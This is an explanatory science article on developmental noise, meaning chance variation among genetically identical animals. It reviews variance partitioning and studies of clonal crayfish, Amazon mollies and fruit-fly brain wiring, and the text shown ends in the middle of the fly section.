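# Developmental noise and behavioral individuality among genetically identical organisms

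## The variation that remains when genes and surroundings are the same

Developmental noise is the variation that chance events in development produce among individuals with the same genes and surroundings. It is easy to see in clones. A marbled crayfish reproduces without mating and passes all her genes to every daughter, yet sisters raised in the same conditions come to move differently, and one comes to dominate the others. Pea aphids also clone themselves. When something large looms over a group of sisters on a plant, some leap off and others go on feeding. Honegger and de Bivort (2018), in *Stochasticity, individuality and behavior*, collect such cases and think it likely that essentially every behavior in every species varies in this way.

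Animals from a single clone still differ from one another when they are raised in uniform tanks. Differences between animals are usually attributed to heredity or environment, but in this case both are the same, as far as anyone can tell. Biologists have spent about a century working out how much variation remains in such cases and what to call it.

Isogenic animals have nearly identical DNA sequences. Some species produce them naturally. The nine-banded armadillo, for example, always bears identical quadruplets because each fertilized egg splits into four embryos, and Leao, Duque and Dietrich (2024), in *What makes each of us unique?*, recommend it for brain research for this reason. Breeders can produce isogenic mice, rats or guinea pigs by mating brothers with sisters for many generations until almost no genetic variation remains. Embryologists can also cut an early embryo in two and let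 each half grow into a whole animal. Identical twins are the closest human equivalent, and *Nonshared environment*, a 2024 article, cites research on clones as a reason to think that chance inside the body helps to make such twins differ.

### Dividing up the variance

Geneticists express the differences within a group as a variance, the average squared distance of the individuals from the group's mean. Variances from independent causes add up. In the simplest version, as Honegger and de Bivort give it,

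$V_P = V_G + V_E$

where $V_P$ is the variance of the trait itself, $V_G$ the part due to genetic differences and $V_E$ the part due to the environment. Researchers can measure the trait, and they can estimate the genetic part from how closely relatives resemble one another. Nobody measures $V_E$. It is what remains after the subtraction. A chance event in an embryo does not pass to that animal's offspring, so it counts as "environment" by default, however little it has to do with food or temperature.

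A fuller version separates what researchers can trace from what they can't:

$V_P = V_G + V_E + V_{G \times E} + V_e$

Here $V_E$ covers only the predictable effects of environmental differences that researchers can identify. $V_{G \times E}$ covers cases where genotypes respond differently to the same conditions. The last term, $V_e$, is again a remainder, the residual variation left after researchers have accounted for the genetic and environmental differences they measured. It includes developmental noise, measurement error, and the effects of the microenvironment, which is the small local differences in conditions that an experimenter cannot remove or does not record.

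Suppose that activity scores have a variance of 10 in an outbred stock and 6 in an isogenic line in the same cages. The isogenic line has almost no genetic variance, so its variance of 6 must come from other causes. The difference of 4, or 40% of the outbred variance, is genetic. If the experimenter recorded no differences between the cages, the other 6 units are residual.

That calculation is valid only if the non-genetic variance is the same in both stocks, which cannot safely be assumed. Inbreeding fixes harmful recessive genes, as Honegger and de Bivort point out, and the development of a weakened animal may be more easily disturbed. If inbreeding had raised the non-genetic variance from 5 to 6, the true genetic share in the outbred stock would be 50%. Measurement error that is equal in both stocks cancels out of the genetic variance of 4, but it remains in the non-genetic variance of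 6, where it cannot be distinguished from individuality.

### Wright's guinea pigs

The idea of an irreducible remainder goes back at least to 1920, when the American geneticist Sewall Wright published a paper on piebald guinea pigs, whose white patches vary widely in extent. Denis and Legerski (2006), in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*, quote his division of the causes of this variation into heredity (H), the environment that littermates share before birth (E), and a residue that he attributed largely to irregularity in development (D).

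Wright estimated their sizes with path analysis, a method he invented. Each arrow from a cause to an effect has a number, the path coefficient. The squares of the coefficients for independent causes add up to one, so here $h^2 + e^2 + d^2 = 1$. To find the correlation between two animals, one multiplies the coefficients along each path that joins them and adds the products. Littermates in a fully inbred family have no hereditary differences, so the only path between them runs through E. Their correlation is therefore $e \times e$, and subtracting it from one, as before, gives the share of the variation due to D, $1 - e^2$.

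Wright observed that feed, weather and the mother's health are nearly identical for all members of a litter, so they can hardly explain why littermates differ. He found that such shared factors had little effect and attributed most of the non-genetic variance to "the intangible sort of causes to which the word chance is applied".

In 1906 the US Bureau of Animal Industry began mating guinea pigs brother to sister. Wright's bulletin for the Department of Agriculture, *Effects of Inbreeding and Crossbreeding*, describes 23 of the resulting families, which descended from 23 females and 9 males. The families' coats diverged until Families 38 and 39 were only about 20% white on average and Families 13 and 31 about 90%. By then an observer could usually tell at a glance which family a new litter came from. These differences show that heredity affects the coat, but coats still varied within families,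 where few hereditary differences remained.

Wright and his doctoral student Herman Chase later quantified this as percentages of the variance in coat pattern. *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the ‘Gloomy Prospect’* (Davey Smith, 2011) reproduces their figures.

| Source of variation | Random-bred stock | Inbred strain |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity | 40 | 0 |
| Sex | 2 | 3 |
| Mother's age and other factors common to littermates | 6 | 8 |
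| Factors not common to littermates | 52 | 89 |

Removing hereditary variation makes everything else a larger share of a smaller total, so the jump from 52% to 89% does not mean that inbred animals are noisier. Without the 40 points due to heredity, 60 remain in the random-bred column, and 52 is 87% of 60, close to the 89% in the inbred strain. The two columns agree closely, but percentages alone cannot show whether the absolute spread was the same in both stocks.

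Wright and Chase scored the coats independently of each other and found that measurement error accounted for only a minor part of the 89%. Jenkins (2024), in *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance*, notes that Wright thought the rest included the effects of such things as an embryo's position in the uterus and its blood supply. These differ between littermates and are environmental in the ordinary sense. The 89% is therefore the residual variation, and developmental noise is an unknown part of it.

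Wright also explained how a spread of this kind can produce a trait that an animal either has or lacks. Guinea pigs normally have three toes on each hind foot, but in some inbred strains some of the young had a fourth. In 1934 he proposed that an underlying quantity varies continuously and that the extra toe appears only above a threshold. In Jenkins's restatement of the model for isogenic animals, all of them have the same average tendency, chance scatters them around it, and those beyond the threshold develop the toe. If the scatter follows a normal distribution and the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, about 16% of the animals will have the toe.

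### Gärtner's third component

Klaus Gärtner found the same remaining variation while trying to produce uniform laboratory animals, which give cleaner experiments. For decades, he and others inbred rats and mice and standardized their living conditions. Honegger and de Bivort report that 30 years of this work removed only 20–30% of the variance in a number of traits. Gärtner called the other 70–80% the intangible variance and treated it as a third component beside genes and environment. Davey Smith adds that laboratory rats varied almost as much as wild rats, whose living conditions differed far more.

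Differences in the womb could have caused the remaining variation, since standardized cages don't control conditions before birth. To test this, Gärtner split embryos at the eight-cell stage and transferred each half to a different surrogate mother, so that the twins shared their genes but not their uterus. If the uterus were the main source of the remaining variance, these twins should differ much more than twins carried by one mother. Davey Smith reports that splitting and transfer experiments in rodents and cattle ruled out the prenatal environment as a major source. Leao and colleagues report that genes and shared environment left 70–80% of the variance in body weight unexplained in the split-embryo work. Honegger and de Bivort give the same range for the inbreeding program, so it is better read as a rough summary of Gärtner's results than as one precise estimate.

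He suspected the egg, because eggs differ in the molecules their cytoplasm contains and those differences might affect development. Honegger and de Bivort think that much of the variance, perhaps most, comes instead from chance in molecules and cells, and there are good physical reasons to expect some. A cell may hold only a few copies of a protein that switches a gene on, and only two copies of most genes. Small numbers fluctuate more in proportion to their size. A count that averages 10 typically varies by about 3, or 30%, while a count that averages 10,000 varies by about 1%. Positive feedback between genes can then turn such a fluctuation into a lasting difference by pushing a cell into one of two stable states, and later development builds on the result. Up to a quarter of all genes differ in activity between isogenic fruit flies from nominally identical laboratory conditions. Nobody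 has yet traced, step by step, how a chance molecular event becomes a difference between whole animals, and researchers still dispute whether hidden environmental causes could explain the remaining variation instead.

### Plasticity, canalization and developmental stability

Three other terms, which are easy to confuse with noise, describe whether and how development responds to events along the way.

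Plasticity is the ability of one genotype to develop differently in different environments. *Epigenetic control of variation and stochasticity in metabolic disease* (Panzeri and Pospisilik, 2018) gives the example of ants, among which the same genotype can produce a worker or a soldier. The paper also describes a strain of mice that shows both plasticity and what looks like noise. The mice are genetically identical, but their coats range from yellow to brownish agouti, depending on chemical marks near one gene that do not change the DNA sequence. When the mothers eat a diet rich in methyl groups, the raw material of those marks, a smaller proportion of their pups are yellow. This effect of diet is plasticity, but coat color also varies among pups whose mothers ate the same food, and developmental noise is the obvious candidate to explain that residual variation.

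Canalization is the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental differences. For example, Wright's inbred guinea pig families differed from one another in color, growth and fertility, but eleven of them produced no recorded four-toed animal between 1906 and 1915. In the threshold model, many different genotypes can fall well below the threshold for a fourth toe, and all of them produce the same three-toed foot.

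Developmental stability is the ability of development to reach the same outcome despite its own chance events. Jenkins gives the example of a person's arms, which grow for years without communicating with each other and still end up almost equal in length. Because both arms have the same genes and nearly the same surroundings, the small difference between them is a fair measure of noise. Stability varies considerably from trait to trait. Leao and colleagues report that in isogenic grasshoppers, the positions of the cell bodies of certain large nerve cells differ by up to several hundred micrometers between animals, but the paths their fibers take to their targets vary by only about 20 micrometers.

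### How identical is "genetically identical"?

Animals described as genetically identical are only ever approximately so. Brother–sister mating removes genetic variety gradually. In theory, about 7% of the original heterozygosity (the share of genes at which an animal carries two different versions) remains after twelve generations. In Wright's Family 31, two lines of descent separated in the third generation. In one line, 5 of 18 matings produced any four-toed young, while in the other 25 of 27 did, so animals within this inbred family clearly differed genetically. New mutations also arise as breeding continues, and Wright thought it quite probable that one caused a leg deformity that appeared in Family 24.

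Clones and identical twins avoid the first problem, but their cells mutate as they divide. Leao and colleagues cite estimates of about three new mutations per cell division in the first three divisions of an embryo and about one per division after that. By 20 weeks of gestation, the cells that will give rise to neurons have 200 to 400 mutations each. Mobile stretches of DNA also alter a cell's genome by moving to new positions in it. Most of these changes probably have no noticeable effect. Honegger and de Bivort count them among the sources of chance variation, which seems right, since they arise by accident during development even though they change the DNA. Genetic variety left over in an inbred line, however, is inherited, and an experimenter who overlooks it will overestimate the noise.

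### Repeatability

With a coat pattern, one look is enough. Behavior changes from hour to hour, and a crayfish that sits still on Monday may be restless on Tuesday. Behavioral individuality means differences between individuals that persist when the same individuals are tested again, so a researcher has to test each animal more than once and separate the lasting differences from the passing ones. The standard measure is repeatability, the variance between individuals divided by the total:

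$R = V_{between} / (V_{between} + V_{within})$

$V_{within}$ is the variance among repeated tests of one animal, including the effects of changes in its mood and of scoring errors. R ranges from 0, when an animal's score today doesn't help predict its score tomorrow, to 1, when every animal gets the same score on every test. R is also the expected correlation between two tests of the same animals.

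Go back to the isogenic line with a variance of 6, and suppose that the repeatability of a single test is 0.30. Then 1.8 units lie between animals and 4.2 within them. A single test is a poor guide to any one animal. Average four tests, though, and the within-animal part shrinks to a quarter, 1.05, while the between-animal part stays at 1.8. The reliability of the average is 1.8 / (1.8 + 1.05), or 0.63. In general the average of n tests has a reliability of

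$nR / (1 + (n - 1)R)$

which gives 1.2 / 1.9 = 0.63 for four tests and 0.81 for ten. So a low repeatability is compatible with real and lasting differences that take patience to detect.

The formula assumes that passing fluctuations are independent from test to test. Four tests in one afternoon violate this assumption, because an animal that happens to be hungry that day will score unusually in all four, and the effect of its hunger will be mistaken for a lasting trait. Spreading the tests over weeks solves this problem, but it doesn't remove the effect of a cage that stands next to a warm pipe for the whole experiment. That effect lasts as long as the effect of an accident in the embryo, so it is included in the same 1.8 units.

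## Behavioral individuality in clonal crayfish and clonal fish

A difference between clones counts as behavioral individuality only if it persists on retesting, preferably weeks later. To connect it with developmental noise, researchers also have to confirm that the animals are clones and raise them in conditions that are as uniform as possible, starting as soon after birth as possible. This is practical in only a few species, including the marbled crayfish and the Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish. Experiments on the crayfish have found a very wide range of differences, but most did not retest behavior. The fish experiments provide better evidence because they did.

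### Marbled crayfish

Marbled crayfish are all female and first appeared in the German aquarium trade in the mid-1990s. *Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness* describes them as a single, genetically homogeneous clone descended from the sexually reproducing slough crayfish of Florida.

Biologists in Germany founded a laboratory stock of marbled crayfish from one female in 2003 and tested whether its members were clones. They examined two microsatellites, which are short repeated stretches of DNA whose lengths often differ between individuals. Marbled crayfish carry two versions of different lengths at each site. Sexual reproduction would pass on one or the other at random, so siblings would soon have different combinations. All 21 animals tested, from this stock and two other German populations, had the same combination. Among 20 siblings of a related species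 that reproduces sexually, 11 had one combination and 9 had another. Two sites are too few to detect every new mutation, but enough to show that marbled crayfish do not shuffle their genes when they reproduce, as sexual species do.

The biologists then raised sisters from the same clutch in several settings, from furnished aquariums to plastic plates with one animal in each small well. They gave all the animals the same pellet food, always more than the animals could eat. They attributed the residual variation to development, in which they deliberately included the effects of any microenvironment they had failed to control.

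For their first two stages (a stage is the time between two molts), young crayfish live on yolk and cling to their mother. One brood of 32 passed through these stages at almost the same pace, partly because the biologists used only clutches whose embryos had developed at a uniform speed. The young began to feed in the third stage, which the fastest finished in 10 days and the slowest in 27. Timing varied about as much among animals raised alone in wells, so competition for food cannot fully explain the differences. By day 164, the heaviest animal in one group raised together weighed about 20 times as much as the lightest.

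Eight sisters from one clutch spent their whole lives together in a single aquarium. Their histories, in days after hatching, were as follows.

| Sister | First spawning | Independent young by day 430 | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 219 | 437 |
| 2 | 160 | 66 | 626 (killed) |
| 3 | 168 | 153 | 610 |
| 4 | 183 | 73 | 571 |
| 5 | 315 | 92 | 910 |
| 6 | 328 | 52 | 568 |
| 7 | 500 | 0 | 626 (killed) |
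| 8 | 531 | 0 | 626 (killed) |

The biologists killed three of the sisters for tissue samples, so the range of natural lifespans, 437 to 910 days, comes from only five animals. The eight sisters are also not independent cases, because they shared a tank for life and an early start by one may have held back another.

The amount of variation also depended on the housing. The biologists divided another clutch among three types of container at the same temperature. On day 25, the young in a large aquarium with shelters were spread over four stages, while those in smaller containers were spread over only two. The twentyfold range in weight might therefore have been different in another kind of tank.

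The clearest lasting difference is in color. Each of the several hundred animals the biologists examined had its own marbling pattern. Daughters did not resemble their mothers, and even the left and right sides of a single animal did not match. The biologists followed ten adults for up to 880 days and through as many as eight molts. The markings grew with the animal and changed only moderately in structure, so each individual remained recognizable.

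Other traits varied much less. The biologists counted the smell organs on the antennae and the taste bristles on the legs of 182 juveniles. Within a clutch and stage, the standard deviation was only about 5% of the average. Noise does vary from trait to trait, but by less than a comparison of this 5% with the twentyfold range in weight suggests. The twentyfold figure compares two extreme animals, whereas a standard deviation of 5% in a group of ten would put the highest count about 16% above the lowest. Weight also rises with roughly the cube of length, so an animal 20 times as heavy is only about 2.7 times as long. And the counts compare animals at the same stage, which removes differences in how fast they molt. Still, a 16% difference in counts is much smaller than a 170% difference in length. This is consistent with early patterning being fairly precise and small differences accumulating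 over months of feeding and growth.

The biologists put three groups of five sisters in tanks without shelters. The sisters in each group were equal in size, and none had yet shown any aggression. Over the next 34 days, each group developed a hierarchy, with one dominant animal, one or two below her and two or three at the bottom. Dominant animals became more aggressive and grew much faster, although the others also had unlimited food and ate regularly. Such pronounced hierarchies did not form in tanks with shelters. The experiment shows that near-identical animals can end up in very different roles. But any hierarchy gives its members different ranks, and these tests can't show whether the dominant sister would have behaved differently from the others if she had lived alone.

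The biologists noted that animals kept alone differed in behavior. Most sat upright when resting, but some lay on their backs. Some molted in the morning and others at night. Most mothers removed decaying eggs from their clutch, but a few left them there. The biologists described these differences without calculating a repeatability for any of them, which matters because a crayfish's behavior changes with her condition. *Reproductive stage affects the daily behavioral patterns of parthenogenetic marbled crayfish* reports 24-hour recordings in which females carrying eggs or about to lay them spent most of their time in the shelter, while non-reproductive females were more active. Sisters whose first spawnings are a year apart will often be in different reproductive stages on the same day, so an observer who sees them only once could mistake a temporary effect of reproductive stage for a lasting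 individual difference.

Crayfish are well suited to retesting. In signal crayfish, which reproduce sexually, *Personality, density and habitat drive the dispersal of invasive crayfish* reports repeatabilities of 0.29 to 0.35 for activity, boldness, climbing and similar measures. The marbled crayfish experiments lack such repeatability estimates.

### Amazon mollies raised alone

The Amazon molly is an all-female species that arose about 100,000 years ago, when two related species of fish interbred. A female needs sperm from a male of a related species to start her eggs developing, but his DNA normally does not enter them. Her young are therefore copies of her, with rare exceptions such as new mutations and fragments of male DNA. The species has an advantage over inbred mice and guinea pigs for research on noise because each fish carries one set of genes from each ancestral species, and so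 escapes the weakening effects of inbreeding. Newborn mollies also need no parental care, so researchers can separate them on the day they are born.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested whether social contact makes clonal fish behave differently from one another. They expected isolated fish to show little individuality. Social contact might then create it, for example by sorting fish into leaders and followers, or suppress it by encouraging them to copy one another. The mothers were seven sisters from a single brood, and periodic genetic sampling confirmed that the strain was clonal. The team took 12 newborns from each of eight broods. Four lived alone from birth, four lived together for 7 days and then alone, and four lived together for 28 days and then alone. Each isolated fish had a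 quarter of a tank, behind a sponge wall that let water and smells through but blocked sight and contact.

At seven weeks, each fish took an open-field test. The experimenters placed her in a bare circular arena, gave her three minutes to settle inside a cylinder, then removed the cylinder and used software to measure how far she swam in five minutes. Each fish took the test four times, once every other day. Two of the 96 fish died before testing, leaving 94.

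| Treatment | Fish | Repeatability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone from birth | 31 | 0.35 | 0.13–0.52 |
| 7 days together | 31 | 0.35 | 0.13–0.57 |
| 28 days together | 32 | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 |

About a third of the variation in activity was between individuals, even among fish that had never met another fish. At a repeatability of 0.35, the average of four tests has a reliability of about 0.68, so the team could rank the fish reasonably well. The absolute amount of variation was close to what members of the team had found in the Atlantic molly, an ancestral species that reproduces sexually. Because the two results come from separate experiments, they are only weak evidence that genetic variety adds little to differences in activity.

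The finding about social experience is weaker than the finding that individuality exists. The intervals are wide, and an experiment of this size could easily have missed a moderate effect. Fish with the most social experience had, if anything, the smallest differences between them. The four tests also took only about a week, which is long enough to rule out differences that last a single day but provides little evidence about whether they last for months.

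After readers raised a problem with the paper on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had assigned the body sizes to the wrong fish. With the right sizes, smaller fish were slightly more active than larger ones. The conclusions about individuality and social experience did not change.

### Differences on the first day of life

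Fish that differ at seven weeks might have differed at birth or diverged later. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues investigated which was true in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022). They moved 40 newborn mollies into separate compartments and photographed them every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. Camera failures, escapes and deaths left 26 fish with complete records of about 924,000 photographs each. Because tracking software makes more mistakes with tiny fish, the team corrected every frame of the first day by hand.

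The fish already differed on that day. The repeatability of swimming speed, measured hour by hour, was 0.65, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.80. The eleven hourly measurements share whatever state the fish was in that day, such as the aftereffects of being netted that morning. This raises the figure, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.35 from the open-field tests. The later weeks provide better evidence of individuality. Fish that swam faster than their sisters in the first week still tended to do so in the tenth, and the correlations were positive between every pair of weeks.

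The differences in the fish's predicted speeds also grew over the ten weeks, and repeatability rose gradually. A fish's speed predicted her speed five weeks later better at older ages than in the early weeks. Body size and growth rate explained less than 1% of the variation in speed over the whole period. Laskowski and colleagues think feedback between behavior and its consequences may drive the divergence, as when an active fish finds more food and the food changes her further.

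Cloned fish can become more distinct from one another without each fish's behavior becoming less varied. In *Developmental arcs of plasticity in whole movement repertoires of a clonal fish*, Ehlman, Scherer and colleagues (2025) tracked 45 cloned mollies five times a second for their first 28 days and measured how varied each fish's movements were within an hour. Variety rose until about day 17 and then fell, although they had expected it to decline steadily as the fish learned that their tanks never changed. Some fish spent up to 90% of an hour in one type of movement, while others divided their time among many types.

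Laskowski and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth. Their data fit this conclusion well but do not cover the first hours after birth. Amazon mollies usually give birth around dawn, and caretakers found the young during morning checks, then netted them one at a time. The team acknowledges that different experiences in those hours could have started the differences in behavior. A later experiment on the same species makes this more plausible, because water carrying the smell of a predator changed the average swimming speed of newborn mollies on their first day.

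### Consequences for reproduction

In *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023) followed clones into adulthood and counted their young to see whether small differences in swimming speed matter much to a fish. They isolated newborn mollies, filmed them for 28 days and kept them until day 280. The 34 females with complete reproductive records produced 152 broods, and the team measured 2,522 of the offspring.

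Females differed consistently from one another across broods, with a repeatability of 0.40 for offspring size and 0.18 for the number of offspring per brood. In early life, repeatability had been 0.37 for activity and 0.18 for time spent feeding. The trade-off between having more offspring and having larger ones explained little of the differences between females. After the team adjusted for this trade-off and for each female's size, mother and age at first birth, repeatability fell to 0.13 for offspring size and 0.08 for brood size. Both values stayed above zero, so some females were more productive than others.

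Once a week, the team moved every female to a different breeding tank with a different male, and each female passed through 19 tanks on average. This addresses the common objection that differences between individuals come from differences between their tanks. A tank beside a warm pipe, for example, could not have made one female more productive than another for months. The precaution covers only the breeding period, however, because each fish stayed in her own tank for the first 28 days.

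Early behavior was connected with reproduction only indirectly. Mollies that spent more time feeding in their first month grew larger, and larger fish had larger offspring. Biologists studying crayfish had suspected something similar when they saw sisters diverge as soon as they began to eat. The molly data provide some quantitative support for that suspicion, although a correlation between feeding and growth does not prove that the feeding came first.

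Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that the original paper had left out nine days of additional behavioral tests between the filming and the move to the breeding tanks. All the fish went through the same tests, and the reported results stand. A more serious limitation is that the 34 females came from only three mothers, and growth and reproduction were related to which mother a fish had. The team adjusted for this, but three mothers are too few to show how much mothers matter in general.

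### Predators and mothers

Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, used more mothers and added a threat. They tracked 107 mollies from 13 mothers every second, 12 hours a day, for four weeks from birth. Half of each brood lived in clean water, and the other half shared circulating water with a predatory cichlid. The team fed the cichlid a small molly of another species twice a week, so the water carried the predator's smell and the alarm chemicals of injured prey. The threat should have made the clones more alike if there were one best way to survive a predator, but it might have made them more different if there were several.

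On average, fish exposed to the threat swam somewhat more slowly than fish in clean water and spent more time near the pipe that served as a refuge. Their use of the refuge was also less predictable from hour to hour. The threat did not detectably change how much individuals differed from one another. In both groups, repeatability began low and rose over the four weeks, to more than 0.5 for refuge use.

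The bigger surprise was how much depended on the mother. Gallagher and colleagues divided the variance in each behavior among mothers, individual fish and the remaining variation within each fish:

| Source of variance | Swimming speed | Refuge use |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 66% | 2% |
| Individual fish | 6% | 27% |
| Within a fish | 28% | 71% |

Differences in swimming speed between clones were mostly differences between families. Differences between mothers accounted for 66% of the variance, though this estimate is uncertain (interval 37% to 89%), and differences between fish with the same mother accounted for only 6%. An analysis that ignored mothers would have attributed the combined 72% to individual fish. The estimate for mothers also includes the effects of anything else siblings share, such as the tank they were born in, although the team did adjust for the time of year.

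This conflicts with the earlier first-day experiment, in which Laskowski and colleagues found no sign that the mother affected speed. Gallagher and colleagues think their larger sample let them separate the effects of mothers from those of individuals, which seems likely. The earlier experiment had 26 fish from eight mothers, about three per mother. Its test for a maternal effect was also fairly insensitive. Laskowski and colleagues checked whether adding mothers improved a model that already gave every fish her own average speed, which left little variation for mothers to explain.

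The title *Born This Way* reflects the team's view that individuality is set before birth. The maternal effect on swimming speed supports this view, but the evidence is weaker for refuge use, on which mothers had almost no effect. Individuals differed only slightly in refuge use at first, and the differences became clear over the following weeks. A predator's smell did not change how these differences developed. That doesn't show they were set before birth, because the fish could equally have diverged afterward in ways the smell doesn't affect.

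But exposure to a predator can change how much individuals differ. In *Predator exposure early in life shapes behavioral development and individual variation*, Scherer, Laskowski and colleagues (2024) reared 47 cloned mollies and clipped their food to a bottle of water three times a week. For about half of the fish, the bottle held a live cichlid. The fish that saw the predator often differed less from one another than the other fish did, and their differences stayed steady over four weeks. Among the others, differences in feeding time widened while differences in activity shrank, so individual differences do not always grow over time, even in this species. The results of the two experiments might conflict because these fish saw the predator instead of only smelling it, had lived with their siblings for two weeks before the experiment began, and were observed only at meals.

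The maternal effect is harder to classify. All 13 mothers in Gallagher and colleagues' experiment belonged to the same clone, were of similar age, had grown up in the same conditions and had never met a predator. Yet their broods swam at consistently different speeds, and a mother's own speed did not predict that of her young. The team suggests that the mothers may have differed in the supplies or hormones they gave their eggs, or in inherited chemical marks on the DNA. Because a mother's body is part of an embryo's surroundings, such variation is not developmental noise in the offspring, though it may well have started as developmental noise in the mothers.

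## How random brain wiring becomes a stable habit in flies

The molly experiments show that clones differ early in life and keep differing, but they do not show where in the animal the differences lie. To find out, a researcher has to measure an animal's behavior, examine the same animal's brain and then change whatever seems to matter there. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* suits this work because its brain is small and geneticists can make chosen groups of its neurons glow or silence them. In one case, neurobiologists have traced most of the steps from chance events among the cells of a developing brain to the path an adult fly takes toward objects it sees.

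### Lateral inhibition

The dorsal cluster neurons form two clusters, one on each side of the fly's head. Each neuron sends a long fiber, called an axon, across the brain to the visual center on the opposite side, where it ends in one of two regions, the lobula or the medulla. In *Mutual inhibition among postmitotic neurons regulates robustness of brain wiring in Drosophila* (2013), Langen, Koch and colleagues counted these neurons in genetically identical flies. Clusters had 35 to 43 neurons, with an average of 38, and about 12 neurons per cluster sent their axons to the medulla.

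It is hard to predict which 12 neurons will send their axons to the medulla. All the neurons in a cluster descend from one stem cell and carry the same molecular markers of cell type, and the order in which they form doesn't predict where their axons end. Crowding is the only useful clue. In the densely packed middle of a cluster, one neuron in every four to eight sent its axon to the medulla, compared with one in every one or two at the sparse top and bottom.

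Lateral inhibition, in which neighboring cells that start out alike push each other into different fates, would produce this pattern. The protein Delta on the surface of one cell activates the protein Notch on the cell next to it, and a cell with active Notch makes less Delta. If cell A starts with slightly more Delta than cell B, it activates B's Notch a little more strongly. B then makes less Delta, so A's Notch becomes less active and A makes still more Delta. If each round of signaling doubled the gap between them, a difference of 1% would grow to 64% in six rounds. If B had started with the extra 1%, the two cells' fates would have been reversed. Proteins present in small numbers easily fluctuate by more than 1%, so chance can determine which cell takes which fate.

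This process sorts the axons of the dorsal cluster neurons. At first they all grow toward the medulla. Between about 25 and 50 hours after the larva becomes a pupa, most retract to the lobula and a few stay. Langen and colleagues found that at about 32 hours most of the neurons had high Notch activity, while a scattered minority had low activity. They proposed that the low-Notch neurons keep their axons in the medulla, about one from each small group of neighbors.

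To test the idea, researchers adapted a computer model of lateral inhibition to the irregular shape of real clusters. The model gave 12.3 medulla axons per cluster, close to the 11.9 in the comparison flies. It also predicted that weakening Notch would raise the number to 17.3, with the extra axons in clumps. When the researchers weakened Notch in real neurons, the number rose from 12.3 to 18.0, and the axons clumped. The Notch result is much better evidence than the match with normal flies, since a model fitted to normal flies ought to reproduce them.

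Lateral inhibition also limits the variation. When a single neuron lost Notch and its axon went to the other region, neighboring axons ended in the complementary one, and the overall pattern persisted. So the fate of any one neuron can be nearly random while the total stays near 12.

The team later found a second random step. In *Sequential and independent probabilistic events regulate differential axon targeting during development*, Andriatsilavo, Barata and colleagues (2025) filmed the axons as they grew. Neurons with active Notch sent their axons to the lobula, as before, but those with inactive Notch could still connect to either the lobula or the medulla. Some of their axons built up stiff internal rods called microtubules, which held them in place, and these axons connected to the medulla. The others retracted to the lobula. "We cannot predict in advance which cells it will be", Maheva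 Andriatsilavo says in the Paris Brain Institute's *The stochastic aspect of brain development*.

Because the two sides of the brain go through these steps separately, they rarely end up equal. As an invented example, suppose that 16 axons on each side reach the undecided state and each has an independent 75% chance of staying in the medulla. Each side then keeps 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and the difference between the sides has a standard deviation of about 2.4. A fly with 14 on one side and 11 on the other would not be unusual.

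In a later sample of 103 flies, the team counted between 22 and 68 dorsal cluster neurons and between 6 and 23 axons in the medulla, and concluded that they had previously underestimated the variation. A bigger sample tends to have a wider range, but the 2013 counts had a standard deviation of only 2 neurons, so sample size alone can't explain a range of 22 to 68. The new automatic method of tracing neurons, or the particular stock of flies, probably explains some of the change. Whatever the cause, most flies were fairly symmetrical in their medulla axons, and a few were very lopsided.

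### Two black stripes

Bassem Hassan's team at the Paris Brain Institute then asked whether the lopsidedness affects a fly's behavior. They posted a preprint, which gives the figures, in 2019 and published the finished study in *Science* in March 2020.

The researchers put each fly on a round platform surrounded by water. Beyond the water were bright walls with two black vertical stripes directly opposite each other. Flies head for dark, high-contrast objects, so the fly repeatedly walks toward one stripe, meets the water, turns around and walks toward the other. Biologists call this setup Buridan's paradigm, after the medieval philosopher associated with the problem of choosing between two identical options. Some flies walk back and forth along a narrow line, while others wander all over the platform. The researchers mainly measured how far each fly strayed from the straight line between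 the stripes, which is in effect the width of its path.

The team tested the same flies three times, once every other day. Path width on different days correlated at 0.74 to 0.77, so its repeatability was about 0.75, compared with 0.35 for activity in the mollies raised alone. Four-week-old flies were just as consistent. This consistency rules out hunger, recent handling and other passing states as the main cause of the differences between flies. The differences could still be genetic, because the flies came from an ordinary laboratory stock rather than an inbred line.

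The team therefore screened ten lines that had gone through 20 generations of inbreeding, which in theory leaves about 1.4% of the original heterozygosity if siblings mate each time. They picked two with very different averages. In one, the typical path was about as narrow as in the ordinary stock, and in the other it was much wider, so genes influence the average. But flies within each line still differed from one another at least as much as flies in the ordinary stock did, and kept their differences when the team retested them. This suggests that genetic differences cause little of the variation in the ordinary stock, though the team picked only two lines and inbreeding may have added some variation of its own.

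Selective mating is a more direct test of inheritance. The team took 47 males and 37 females from the ordinary stock and mated the three pairs with the narrowest paths and the three pairs with the widest. The two sets of offspring had the same average path width, and each set covered the full range seen in the parents' generation. The Allen Institute, which helped fund the work, reports in *Random chance in early brain development sets adult fruit flies’ personalities* (2020) that two meandering parents could produce a fly that walks in a straight line.

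This rules out strong inheritance but not weak inheritance. When breeders select two groups of parents, they expect the gap between the two sets of offspring to equal the gap between the parents times the heritability. If the parents differed by 20 points and the heritability were 10%, the offspring would differ by only 2 points, which an experiment with a handful of parents and one generation of offspring could easily miss. But individual flies are highly consistent in this trait, and if genes explained most of that consistency, the two sets of offspring would have been plainly different.

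Genes did not explain the stable difference in behavior well, but a variable set of neurons, the dorsal cluster neurons, might. The team tested the 103 flies in the arena, then imaged each fly's brain and reconstructed these neurons. They compared 36 measures of behavior with 37 measures of anatomy. The left–right difference in medulla axons had a correlation of −0.67 with path width, so flies with more asymmetric wiring tended to walk straighter.

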